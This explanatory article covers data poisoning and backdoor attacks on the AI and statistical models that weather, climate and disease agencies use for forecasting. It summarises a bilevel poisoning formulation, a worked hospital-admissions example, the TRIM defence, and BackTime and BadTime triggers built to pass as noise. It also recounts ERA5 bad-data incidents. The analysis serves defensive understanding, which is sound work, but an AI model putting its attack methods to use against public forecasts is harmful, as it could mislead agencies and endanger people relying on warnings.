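# Data poisoning of the models that public agencies use to forecast weather, climate and disease

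## How public agencies turn measurements into forecasts

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the model gives wrong answers, either in general or in cases the attacker has chosen. Computer-security researchers first studied it in spam filters and image classifiers. It now also concerns weather services, climate centres and health agencies, because others collect most of the data these agencies use for forecasting, and some of the agencies have begun to run models trained on past data.

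It is still unclear how serious a danger data poisoning poses to agencies' trained models. Researchers have misled AI weather models in experiments, and there are reports of people tampering with single weather instruments. But in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the EU's Destination Earth programme, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) write that they know of no attack on an AI forecasting model outside theoretical settings. They add that such models have been a realistic option for only a few years.

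### From instrument to weather warning

A weather forecast begins with measurements from land stations, weather balloons, airliners, ships, buoys and, above all, satellites. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body whose global forecasts many national services use, receives around 800 million observations a day. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 million of them are available to ECMWF's forecasting system after quality control, the automatic and human checks that reject doubtful data or give them less weight. Weather centres also thin out dense satellite measurements that largely repeat one another, so not all of the other 740 million are suspect. The UK's Met Office reports more than 50 billion observations a day for its own system, a figure so much larger that the two agencies are probably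 not counting the same thing.

Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used to estimate the current weather, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). The paper counts 49 contributing satellites under United States agencies, 14 under European ones and 3 under Chinese ones. A country's forecast therefore depends largely on instruments that other countries own. Ground stations, balloons and ships supply far less data, but they have more influence than their share suggests because ECMWF uses them to calibrate the satellite instruments and detect their biases.

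Observations never cover the globe evenly, and few fall on the points of the regular grid that a forecasting model uses. Data assimilation fills the gaps by adjusting the background, a short forecast from a few hours earlier, towards the new observations. Imgrund and colleagues describe the adjustment as a balance between two errors, the distance of the estimate from the observations and its distance from the background. Suppose a station reports 20 °C where the background has 16 °C. The new estimate will fall between the two, nearer to whichever has the smaller expected error at that location. Applied to the whole globe, this process produces the analysis, the estimate of the present state of the atmosphere from which the next forecast starts.

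Assimilation both hinders and helps someone who wants to falsify a forecast. A single extreme reading loses much of its influence because it conflicts with the background and with many neighbouring observations. But whatever influence remains enters the analysis, then the next background, and so affects later estimates. Assimilation also has to allow for ordinary measurement noise, so a false reading can pass as noise if the error is small enough.

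Agencies also run a single data assimilation system over decades of old observations to produce a reanalysis, which is a consistent record of past weather. ECMWF's ERA5, which has a grid spacing of about 30 km, is the reanalysis that developers use most to train AI weather models.

A model computes the forecast from the analysis. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for moving air, heat and moisture in each box, in short time steps. Developers train an AI weather model, which contains no such equations, on a long series of past states, usually from a reanalysis. They adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its output for the next state is close to the one in the archive. To make a forecast, the trained model uses today's analysis to predict the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input, and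 repeats this until the forecast covers ten days or more. Most AI weather models therefore depend on data assimilation both for the archive they learned from and for the starting point of each day's forecast.

ECMWF has a prototype called AI-DOP (for direct observation prediction) that learns from observations alone and forecasts from them without an analysis. It steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and can deliver a forecast within minutes of new data arriving, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The same article lists real-time quality control among the difficulties. Such a model has no background against which to weigh a suspicious reading unless its designers supply an equivalent, so it depends more on earlier checks to determine which observations to trust.

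Since no analysis is exact, agencies run an ensemble, which is a set of many forecasts with slightly different starting points or slightly different models, and look at how far the results spread. A forecaster can be fairly confident that a storm will come ashore if 45 of 50 forecasts show it doing so, and will word the warning differently if only 10 do.

Human forecasters still review what the models produce before the public receives a forecast. The US National Hurricane Center blends the output of several models, and Dan Brown, who heads its operations division, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). How well this human check protects against a corrupted model depends on whether forecasters have something else to compare it with. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane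 Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that, from the first advisory on Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, the centre kept its forecast close to that of Google DeepMind's AI model, while many physics-based models wavered and generally showed a weaker storm on a different track. The choice turned out well, as Isaias struck the southeastern United States as a major hurricane. But disagreement between learned and physics-based models could otherwise alert forecasters to a corrupted model, and they now have good reason to settle it in favour of the learned one.

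Agencies still rely mainly on physics-based models to forecast local and sudden hazards. On 3 November 2026 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced one such model for North America, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System. It updates every hour on a 3 km grid, and NOAA (2026) expects it to help forecasters warn of thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods.

### Forecasts, outlooks and projections

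A weather forecast describes particular days up to about two weeks ahead and depends heavily on the analysis it starts from. Agencies now use both equations and learned models to produce these forecasts.

A seasonal outlook covers the months ahead but does not predict the weather on particular days. It states how the odds have shifted, for instance that a warm winter is more likely than usual. Its skill comes from conditions that change slowly, chiefly ocean temperature. Agencies mostly compute outlooks with physics-based models that couple the atmosphere to the ocean, and many add statistical relationships from past seasons, but current observations still matter.

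Climate projections estimate what the climate would be like decades from now if greenhouse gas emissions followed a given path, and they hardly depend on today's weather. The projections behind government assessments come from physics-based models, although researchers are testing learned components and fast learned imitations of whole climate models. Scientists use observations to tune the parts of a model that the equations leave uncertain and to judge the model against the historical record. A false reading this morning could spoil tomorrow's weather forecast, but it would not affect a projection for 2080. Someone would have to distort the long record or the model itself to bias that projection.

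### From clinic to health advice

Disease forecasts rely on less exact data than weather forecasts do. Someone who falls ill waits a few days and perhaps sees a doctor. The doctor may order a test, and a laboratory reports the result. If the patient gets worse, a hospital records an admission, and if the patient dies, a death certificate follows weeks later. Treatment plants also send sewage samples to laboratories, which measure how much of a virus's genetic material the water contains. These measurements can detect infections in people who never seek care. Together, these reports are called surveillance data. In the United States, much of this data goes to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), often through state health departments.

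Each step adds delay, and the delays differ from hospital to hospital. Counts for the most recent weeks are therefore always incomplete, and agencies revise them as late reports come in. Suppose admissions in a region rise from 900 one week to 1,000 the next, but only 80% of the second week's reports have arrived by publication day. The published count then falls from 900 to 800 even though the epidemic is growing. Epidemiologists correct for this with a nowcast, an estimate of the final counts based on how incomplete such counts have been before.

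Some disease forecasting models divide the population into people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, and use equations to describe how the infection spreads among them. Others extend recent trends statistically or use machine learning. The distinction between calculating from equations and learning from data is less clear here than in weather forecasting, because even the equation-based models must estimate the transmission rate from surveillance data. That rate cannot be derived from laws of nature, and it keeps changing with behaviour, immunity and the virus itself, so modellers refit many of their models every week.

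Health agencies seldom rely on one model. For influenza and COVID-19, the CDC has used forecast hubs to collect forecasts from university, company and government teams in one format and combine them into an ensemble. The combined forecast informs decisions about hospital staffing, stocks of antiviral drugs and advice to the public. Agencies also base these decisions on raw surveillance data, so a false report can mislead an agency without passing through any model.

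A weather centre can check a suspicious thermometer reading against the physics of the surrounding air. Disease forecasters have no equation for how many people should have gone to a clinic in a given town last week, and a sharp drop in reported visits may be due to a holiday, a change in testing rules, a broken data link or a real decline in illness.

### AI models in operation at the end of 2026

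ECMWF runs two AI models alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version of the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS Single, ran four times a day in a test phase from October 2023 until it became operational. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, produces 51 forecasts at a time, and ECMWF (2025) introduced it to run alongside the IFS. When both AI models moved to version 2 in May 2026, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of outside models such as Aurora and FourCastNet.

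Both versions start from the IFS analysis and depend closely on it. ECMWF was also changing the IFS at the time of that upgrade, and *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the older AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20% when developers started it from the new analyses. Nobody had tampered with the data. The new analyses came from an improved system, but they differed statistically from those the model had learned from. The developers removed nearly all of the added error by fine-tuning, which meant training the model further on recent operational analyses and on trial output from the new system.

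NOAA built its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) from GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how NOAA fine-tuned GraphCast on its own analyses, ERA5 and other ECMWF data. A 16-day forecast takes about 0.3% of the computing resources that NOAA's physics-based global model needs. NOAA's *Change Log* dates the first version to December 2025. The current version received further fine-tuning on four years of analyses, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026).

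An ensemble version, AIGEFS, has 31 members. A hybrid, HGEFS, combines them with the 31 members of NOAA's physics-based ensemble. NOAA announced all three systems as one operational set. The hybrid mixes two different kinds of model, which should help when one kind makes errors. It offers less protection against false observations, because the AI members use the same starting conditions as the physics-based ones.

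| Agency and model | Output | In operation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, AIFS Single | one global forecast | since 25 February 2025; version 2 since 12 May 2026 | *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*; ECMWF |
| ECMWF, AIFS ENS | 51 global forecasts | since 1 July 2025; version 2 since 12 May 2026 | ECMWF; ECMWF |
| NOAA, AIGFS | one global forecast | since December 2025; version 1.1 since 27 July 2026 | NOAA; National Weather Service |
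| NOAA, AIGEFS and HGEFS | 31 and 62 global forecasts | yes, as one set with AIGFS | NOAA; Wang and colleagues |
| US National Hurricane Center, Google DeepMind's model | storm track, strength and rainfall | in some of the centre's blended guidance since 2026 | The Straits Times |

Other weather services rely less on AI models or use them differently. The Met Office still bases its forecasts and national severe weather warnings on physics-based models, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*. Its scientists are assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 experimentally. It is also developing FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute, but that model was not yet operational when Meteorological Technology International described its storm tests. The China Meteorological Administration launched AI models for short-range warnings in October 2026. One of them uses the past two hours of images from the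 Fengyun-4 satellites to forecast severe storms up to four hours ahead, according to Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026). That model works directly from satellite data, all of it from a single family of satellites.

In disease forecasting, which has no such list of named agency models, the CDC and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control have built their published respiratory forecasts by combining forecasts from many teams. Some but not all of these teams use machine learning, and the group changes from season to season.

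### What counts as data poisoning

Training-data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so that the trained model is wrong in general or in cases the attacker chooses. An input attack, called evasion in the security literature, leaves the model unchanged and corrupts the data it uses to make a given forecast. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. A weather model with a backdoor might forecast well for years but miss a storm whenever the analysis contained a particular arrangement of pressure values.

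Strictly, "data poisoning" means the corruption of training data, but many people use the phrase more broadly, so a headline about poisoned weather data may refer only to someone warming a thermometer. The EU's AI Act, which does not regulate weather forecasting in particular, lists data poisoning and model evasion separately, as quoted by Mahendran and colleagues. It also lists model poisoning, the manipulation of ready-made components that go into a new model. GraphCast is such a component for NOAA, which has to rely on the integrity of a model that another organisation trained.

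The remedy depends on whether the attack corrupted the input or the model. An input attack stops working soon after the false data stop, apart from any error that remains in the background, but a poisoned model stays wrong even on clean data until someone notices and retrains it. In disease forecasting, one false batch of admissions data can corrupt both, because forecasters refit a model every week on the same reports it uses as input. Weather models fine-tuned on recent analyses have a similar link between input and training, but it acts more slowly.

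Attackers would also differ in their aims. Some might want to cause a false alarm about a hurricane or an outbreak, while others might want to hide a real event until it is too late to prepare. Others might want to reduce accuracy or public trust in general, which doesn't require any particular forecast to be wrong. Any of these attacks could have a financial motive. Mahendran and colleagues mention energy and commodity trading, where prices move with the expected weather, and insurance and property values, which respond to projections of flood risk.

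What an attacker can achieve depends on how far into the chain they can reach.

| Access to | In weather | In disease | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | a station thermometer | one clinic or sewage treatment plant | a local input attack |
| One data provider | a satellite operator or a national station network | a hospital group or laboratory company | an input attack in many places at once |
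| The archive | a reanalysis or stored analyses | past surveillance data | training-data poisoning, including backdoors |
| The model | its design and parameters | its code and fitted parameters | better-aimed input attacks or, with the power to change the model, direct sabotage |

Access to a model can mean knowing its contents or being able to change it. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's design and learned parameters, and for many weather models anyone can have this access. ECMWF, for example, released AIFS v2 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Imgrund and colleagues consider white-box access a plausible assumption because developers generally publish the leading systems. Changing the copy that an agency runs would require a break-in or an insider.

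## How poisoned training data changes a forecasting model

Someone who corrupts training data does not set the model's parameters. The agency sets them when it fits the model to whatever data it holds, so the attacker has to choose false data by predicting how the fit will respond. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as a two-level problem, with one optimisation inside another:

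$$\max_{D_p} \; W(D', \theta_p) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta_p \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, \theta)$$

The right-hand part is the agency's ordinary training run. D_tr is the clean training data, D_p is the false data the attacker adds, and ∪ means the agency trains on both. The loss L measures how badly a model with parameters θ (theta) fits the data, and "arg min" selects the parameters with the smallest loss. The result, θ_p, is the poisoned model.

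In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for the D_p that maximizes W, the damage the poisoned model does on D′, a set of clean data on which the attacker measures success. Each candidate D_p leads to a different θ_p, so the attacker has to repeat or approximate the agency's training for every candidate. An attacker who alters existing records instead of adding new ones faces the same problem, with the altered archive in place of D_tr ∪ D_p.

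The kind of attack depends on which cases the attacker puts into D′. If D′ covers a wide range of cases, the attack makes the model worse in general. If it holds only heatwaves in one region, the attacker is trying to spoil those forecasts without affecting the others. For a backdoor, D′ consists of inputs that contain the attacker's chosen pattern.

An attacker without the agency's training data can collect similar data, solve both levels of the problem on it, and hope that the false records do the same harm in the real training set. If the agency trains on a public archive such as ERA5, the attacker can use the archive itself, although being able to read it does not mean being able to alter it.

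### A small example

Suppose a health agency predicts next week's hospital admissions, y, as b times this week's admissions, x, with both counted in hundreds. It chooses b by least squares, which gives the value that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. For this model, that value is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the x². The agency has ten clean pairs, with x from 1 to 10 and y always equal to 1.2x. The sums are 462 and 385, so b = 1.2 and the agency forecasts growth of 20% a week.

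If someone adds one false pair, x = 10 and y = 2, representing a week with 1,000 admissions followed by a week with 200, the sums become 482 and 485, and b falls to 0.99. The agency then forecasts a slight decline while the epidemic grows by a fifth every week.

The attacker can work this out beforehand. With one false pair (x, y) among the ten clean ones, b equals (462 + xy) / (385 + x²). A false pair of (1, 0) would lower b only to 1.197, but (10, 0) would lower it to 0.95. A pair with a larger x has more influence on b, so an attacker limited to the range of the genuine data would choose the largest x and the smallest y available. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with many predictors, where the most damaging false points lay near the corners of the permitted range.

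In this case the agency can find the false pair easily. With b = 0.99 the model predicts 9.9 at x = 10, so the false pair is off by 7.9, while no clean pair is off by more than 2.1. If the agency drops the pair with the largest error and fits again, b returns to 1.2.

If the attacker instead lowers every y by 10%, all ten pairs lie exactly on the line y = 1.08x, so none stands out. The model's forecast growth drops from 20% to 8%. Only a comparison with another record of the same admissions, or a run of forecasts that turn out too low, would reveal the change.

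The two attacks need very different access. A single hospital might manage to submit one false report. To lower every y, though, someone would have to alter the stored training pairs, because under-reporting by all hospitals in all weeks would shrink x and y alike and leave b at 1.2. (An agency can create the same bias by accident if it pairs a fully revised count for one week with a first, incomplete count for the next.)

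### Poisoned regression and trimmed fitting

Jagielski and colleagues call their work the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression, the type of model in the example. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of predictors. Earlier researchers had poisoned other kinds of model, and they cite 2016 work by Alfeld, Zhu and Barford on autoregressive models, which are closer to forecasting because they predict a series from its own past values.

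The 2018 experiments used three datasets, none of which involved forecasting. In one, the model predicted the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's genes, age and other medicines. The other two covered interest rates on loans and sale prices of houses. The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset and added false records until they made up 4% to 20% of the training set. They tested only attacks that make predictions worse overall, and left attacks on chosen cases to later work.

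Their strongest attack starts from copies of genuine records and moves each outcome to the opposite end of its range. It then adjusts the records step by step to increase the damage, refitting the model as it goes. A quicker version draws false records with the same averages and correlations as the genuine ones and pushes their values to the edges of the range. It was usually slightly less harmful, but it ran in a fraction of a second, while the full search could take several minutes, and it required far less knowledge of how the victim trains the model.

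In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times that of the clean model. With 20% false records and LASSO, a common form of regression, the median change in a patient's predicted warfarin dose was 139%, and for one patient in ten it was about 359% or more. At 8%, the attack still changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients. The attack did less harm on the loan data, which a linear model already fitted poorly. False records built from substitute data mostly worked about as well as those built from the real training set, although in one test on house prices they produced less than half the error.

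Established statistical methods for limiting the influence of outliers gave poor protection. On the house-price data, the attack multiplied the error of one model by 60. Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, made the result 3.28 times worse than no defence. These methods probably protect poorly because they are designed for random noise and odd values, whereas the attack produces false records that resemble genuine ones.

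Jagielski and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM, which repeats the step that fixed the small example. Suppose the training set holds n genuine records and some false ones. TRIM fits the model to n records picked at random, then computes every record's error under that fit. It keeps the n records with the smallest errors, fits again, and continues until the loss stops falling. A record dropped in one round can return in the next. In all the tests on the three datasets, the error with TRIM was at most 1% higher than the clean model's.

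TRIM also comes with a guarantee. If the ratio of false to genuine records, α, is below 1, the best solution to the trimming problem has a mean squared error of at most 1 + α/(1 − α) times the loss of the clean model, measured on at least a share 1 − α of the genuine records. With one false record for every five genuine ones, the error on at least 80% of the genuine records is therefore at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss. The proof assumes nothing about what the false records look like.

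TRIM needs to know how many false records to expect, which an agency would have to guess. Its guarantee also applies only to the best possible selection of records, and TRIM can stop at a worse one. If three copies of the false pair (10, 2) are added to the admissions example and the random start leaves out the clean pairs at x = 8, 9 and 10, the fit gives b = 0.52. The three omitted pairs have the largest errors on that line, so TRIM keeps omitting them and stops at 0.52. A start that leaves out the pairs at x = 1, 2 and 3 leads back to 1.2. Running TRIM from many starts and keeping the fit with the smallest loss would solve the problem here, but with large models each extra start requires another training run.

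TRIM's guarantee does not cover lowering every y by 10%, since that leaves no genuine outcomes for TRIM to keep. TRIM also drops the records with the largest errors, and these may well be the ones a forecasting agency most needs, such as those from the first weeks of a new epidemic or from a storm stronger than any before it. A model trained without them would look accurate until the next such event.

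### BackTime: a backdoor in short forecasts

For linear regression, an attacker can calculate exactly how a small change in a false record will move the fitted model. Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers approximate the agency's training with a stand-in model. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *BACKTIME* to plant backdoors in models that forecast several related series at once, which they describe as the first attack of this kind.

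In one backdoor attack, the targeted models use the latest 12 time steps to forecast the next 12. The attacker chooses a shape for the forecast to follow, such as a cone-shaped bump seven steps long. The attacker then adds copies of the bump to the training data, each just after a four-step trigger, so that the model learns to expect the bump after the trigger. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker must also put a trigger into the live data.

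The attacker first trains an ordinary model and finds the moments it forecasts worst, because a trial on traffic data showed that those were the easiest to poison. A small neural network then designs a trigger for each moment, using the six preceding steps and the correlations between the series. It uses no later data, since someone attacking a live system would not have them. To make the trigger look like ordinary noise, a cap keeps it within a fifth of a standard deviation, and a term in the training encourages its ups and downs to cancel out. The procedure alternates between training the stand-in model on the poisoned data, as the agency would, and adjusting the triggers to bring the stand-in's forecasts closer to the bump the attacker wants.

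Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the moments in the training data and 30% of the series. Each poisoned moment involves rewriting four time steps for the trigger and seven for the bump. If none of these overlap, the attack changes up to a third of all time steps in the affected series, or about a tenth of all values in the dataset.

Three of the five datasets record traffic on Californian highways, and one comes from an electricity transformer in China. The fifth, Weather, appears to come from a weather station in Jena, Germany. The paper's appendix describes it as data from nearly 1,600 places in the United States, but the citation and the count of 21 variables point to Jena. The table gives averages over three forecasting models. "Forecast error" is the average distance between forecast and truth when the input contains no trigger. A low "distance from the attacker's shape" means that the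 attack worked. The poisoned models' values for this distance come from inputs with a trigger, and the clean models' values come from inputs without one.

| Dataset | Forecast error, clean model | Forecast error, poisoned model | Distance from the attacker's shape, clean model | Distance from the attacker's shape, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
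| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| Transformer (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

On the three traffic datasets, the poisoned models followed the attacker's shape about as closely as they normally followed the truth. On the transformer data, their distance from the shape was about a quarter larger than their normal forecast error. On the Weather data, it was nearly twice the normal error, though still only a sixth of the clean models' distance from the shape. The poisoning hardly reduced the accuracy of ordinary forecasts, so an agency that judged a model only by its accuracy on clean data would have had no reason to suspect it. On the Weather data, the poisoned models forecast a third better than the clean ones. False data should not improve a model, so the clean models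 were probably poorly trained or varied a good deal from run to run, which makes the exact figures somewhat uncertain.

Much of the effect also seems possible without a carefully designed trigger. When the researchers inserted a fixed trigger of random values at random times in the Weather data, the distance between the model's forecasts and the attacker's target shape fell from 94.43 to 23.76. For one of the three models tested on the PEMS04 traffic data, the random trigger worked better than BackTime's own.

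### BadTime: longer forecasts and more control over training

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BadTime*, attacked models that forecast 96 to 720 steps ahead, rather than twelve, on seven datasets that include the same Weather series. Their attacker also has more power, because it is the outside company to which the victim sends its data for training, and it can change the training procedure as well as the data. This is more like an agency adopting another organisation's model than an agency training its own model on a corrupted archive.

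BadTime spreads its trigger over two input series that strongly influence the series under attack. For each input series, it finds the delay at which that series correlates best with the one under attack and places 14 steps of trigger there. The initial trigger values are real readings that preceded an episode resembling the shape the attacker wants. The attacker then alternates between adjusting these values and adjusting the model, with penalties for sudden jumps and for values outside the historical range.

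By default, the attacker poisons 10% of the training examples. Some of these already resemble the desired shape, and the rest are as unlike it as possible. If all of them resembled it, the model could learn to associate the shape with other features of those examples and rely little on the trigger. The attacker also changes the training objective to give the poisoned examples more weight.

Xiang and colleagues tested six models on each dataset with 96-step forecasts. Across all 42 combinations, the forecasts' average distance from the attacker's shape was 0.72 for clean models and 0.29 for backdoored models, while the ordinary forecast error rose by less than 1%. These errors are on a different scale from BackTime's. On the Weather data, the distance fell from 0.80 to 0.24. In a 720-step test of one model on one dataset, it fell from 0.96 to 0.51, about the size of that model's normal forecast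 error. The paper also reports that the attack still worked when only 1% of the examples were false.

The full attack also relied on a changed training objective, so its result does not show that corrupting 1% of an archive is enough. When the researchers restored the standard objective, the distance from the attacker's shape was 0.56, compared with 0.31 for the full attack and 0.78 for a clean model, which means more than half of the effect had gone. Someone who could only alter the archive would probably have even less effect, because the attacker in that test could still insert the trigger into individual training examples during training. A single reading in an archive appears in many overlapping training examples, so it cannot be false in one and genuine in another.

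A victim can weaken the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. On the Weather series, fine-tuning with 5% of the training data removed about a fifth of the backdoor's effect, 20% removed about two thirds, and 50% removed nearly all of it. Each time, the forecast error on clean data stayed close to that of a clean model, so that error can't be used to tell how much of the backdoor remained. If large weather models behave the same way, the fine-tuning that NOAA and ECMWF already do would weaken a backdoor inherited from earlier training, but a few years of analyses might be too little data to remove it.

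A later revision of the paper also describes TDBA, a backdoor attack from 2026 in which the trigger determines where in the forecast the false shape appears. Unlike in BackTime, the shape does not have to follow the trigger immediately. TDBA's forecasts, like BackTime's, reach at most 12 steps ahead.

### How much the results depend on the test

Xiang and colleagues also ran BackTime on their own 96-step forecasts. It had almost no effect on four of the six models and a moderate effect on the other two. This result calls for some caution because the team was testing a competitor to its own method. Still, BackTime was not designed for forecasts that long, and it is not surprising that a trigger of a few steps loses its influence over 96.

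The two papers also differ on how easy BackTime is to detect. Both teams used the same two programs for finding anomalies and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the transformer data in the table, Lin and colleagues report scores of 0.53 and 0.54, and Xiang and colleagues report averages of 0.63 and 0.64. The two teams used different parts of the data to train the programs and different parts to test them. Neither team tried the checks that a weather service uses, such as comparing a reading with its neighbours or with the background, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a false reading would pass an agency's quality control.

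Researchers had already seen this kind of disagreement with image classifiers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reran four well-known poisoning attacks, first in conditions close to those of the original papers and then with one condition changed at a time. In the first runs, the attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials. When the victim's training included random flips and crops of the images, which is standard practice, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. A backdoor that worked in 69% of trials on one network design worked in as few as 18% on a more common design.

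They also object to the usual practice of stating an attacker's budget as the percentage of the training data that the attacker can change. Success still depended strongly on the size of the dataset even when that percentage was fixed. If forecasting models are similar in this respect, an agency cannot use the 3% in BackTime or the 1% in BadTime to work out what share of its own archive an attacker would have to corrupt.

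### From benchmarks to agency models

The forecasting experiments used far smaller models and datasets than a weather centre does. The largest dataset in either backdoor paper has 358 series, while ERA5's 30 km grid has more than half a million points, with several quantities at many heights above each one. In Xiang and colleagues' timing tests, training a clean model for one pass through the data took between six seconds and about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. An attacker can retrain a model of that size many times while improving a trigger, but the same search with a global weather model would take much more computing.

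Delivering the trigger is also difficult. In the benchmarks, the attacker writes it straight into the model's input. AIFS and AIGFS start from an analysis, so quality control and data assimilation would first reject or dilute a trigger planted in raw observations. It is not known whether anything recognisable would remain, and neither backdoor paper addresses this. The attacker would also need access to both the training archive and, later, the live data, whereas attacks on a model already trained need only the live data. General poisoning, without a trigger, doesn't require access to the live data, but an agency is more likely to notice it because the model gets worse on clean data too.

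The gap in scale is much smaller for disease forecasting. Weekly admissions for 50 states over three years come to 7,800 numbers, only a few times the 1,400 records in each regression experiment. Some teams fit fairly simple statistical models to such data, so the regression results probably apply more directly to these models than any of the backdoor experiments do to a global weather model. But Jagielski and colleagues did not test a disease forecast, and 20% of a national surveillance record is far more than a single hospital or laboratory could falsify.

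## Whether weather and climate archives can be poisoned

Developers usually train an AI weather model on ERA5 and then fine-tune it on recent operational analyses, as NOAA and ECMWF did. To poison such a model, an attacker would have to get false data into ERA5, the operational analyses, or the copy of either that the developer downloads.

### What ERA5 contains

ERA5 describes the atmosphere, the land surface and ocean waves for every hour from January 1940 to a few days ago. ECMWF produces it on a 31 km grid with 137 levels from the ground to a height of 80 km. The archive is so large that the US National Center for Atmospheric Research's copy of *ERA5.1*, a partial rerun covering only seven years, takes up 175.54 terabytes.

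ECMWF uses one fixed version of its physics-based model for the whole record, so a change in the data should reflect the weather rather than new software. To save time, it computed several periods in parallel and joined them, which can leave small jumps where they meet. A ten-member ensemble on a coarser grid shows roughly how uncertain each value is. The uncertainty is larger for earlier years and for places with few observations, such as the Southern Hemisphere before satellites.

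ECMWF first releases each day of ERA5 data about five days later, in a provisional version called ERA5T. About two months after each month ends, ECMWF overwrites that month's data with the final version in the Climate Data Store, its public download service. The store holds only part of the archive, converted to a regular latitude-longitude grid. The full archive is in a separate system called MARS. By 2023 ERA5 had more than 100,000 registered users, according to Hersbach's *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940*.

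### The argument that poisoning is impractical

Mahendran and colleagues, who work for the technology company Eviden, considered this threat in their white paper for Destination Earth. ECMWF, which runs part of the programme, published the paper, and two of the three reviewers are ECMWF staff. However, the paper carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

They call training-data poisoning "quite impractical". An attacker would need to be able to alter the training data, which are mostly well-documented historical records such as ERA5, where they expect changes to be easy to detect. Even a successful change could affect only models trained later, not those already in use. They make an exception for forecasting systems that retrain continuously, and they consider attacks on live input more serious.

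The argument is convincing for the finished archive. Someone who changed the data for 1987 in the Climate Data Store would create a mismatch with every copy that users had already downloaded. But somebody would have to compare the copies, and copies that nobody has tampered with also differ. Data from the store do not exactly match those in MARS because they are converted to another grid. An early download may contain ERA5T where a later one has the final version, and in one common file format, a file with only one of the two versions has no label to show which. A user who noticed a difference might well assume that an official correction caused it.

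A strange value would not by itself suggest tampering either. ECMWF's list of known issues includes surface winds of up to about 300 metres per second, several times as fast as those in the worst hurricanes. These winds appear in a few places a few times a year. The list also includes "rain bombs", which are implausibly heavy rainfall over small areas, mostly in Africa. ECMWF has documented these errors but left them in the archive.

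An attacker could also affect ERA5 without tampering with the archive itself. ECMWF makes each new month from observations that other organisations send, and a false observation that passes quality control becomes part of the record. Unusual snow reports have entered ERA5 this way at least twice, though there is no suggestion that anyone falsified them.

### Two sets of bad snow reports

In autumn 2021 ECMWF's reanalysis team found that ERA5T had taken in anomalous snow depth reports from Central Asia. The team withdrew the reports and reran the affected months. ECMWF told users about the correction on 1 December in *Final validated ERA5 product to differ from ERA5T for Sep-Dec 2021* (2021). The errors mainly affected snow depth and soil moisture in a few fairly small areas, and to a lesser extent temperature and humidity near the ground. The correction slightly changed most quantities everywhere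 on the globe.

ERA5T was free of the problem from 15 November, and the final version differs from it for 1 September to 13 December. ECMWF may have taken longer than the eleven weeks between 1 September and 15 November to find the error. Its documentation states that incorrect snow observations may also have entered ERA5 before September, until their effects "became noticeable". The stricter quality control applies only from September 2021, probably because that was the earliest month ECMWF had not yet made final, so the first bad report could be much older. Any bad reports from earlier years are presumably still in the archive.

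Something similar happened in the Alps in 2024. ECMWF told users in early October that snow depth reports that did not represent their surroundings had affected ERA5T since July. EMD International's *ERA5 data from July to October 2024 will differ from ERA5T* (2024) describes this as only the second such correction since late 2019. EMD makes software for planning wind farms. Its staff measured the effect in *2024 Jul-Oct Wind Speed and Solar Radiation Differences* (Thøgersen, Sørensen and Ahsbahs, 2024) by comparing the provisional and final data for July at 765 points in and around the Alps and 1,000 random points around the world. The table shows the largest difference at any point, first in the monthly average and then at any single time.

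| Quantity | Alps, monthly average | Alps, single time | World, monthly average | World, single time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | 4.0 °C | 12.1 °C | 0.4 °C | 6.5 °C |
| Wind at 100 m | 0.14 m/s | 7.6 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 13.3 m/s |
| Sunlight reaching the ground | 18 W/m² | 524 W/m² | 10 W/m² | 633 W/m² |

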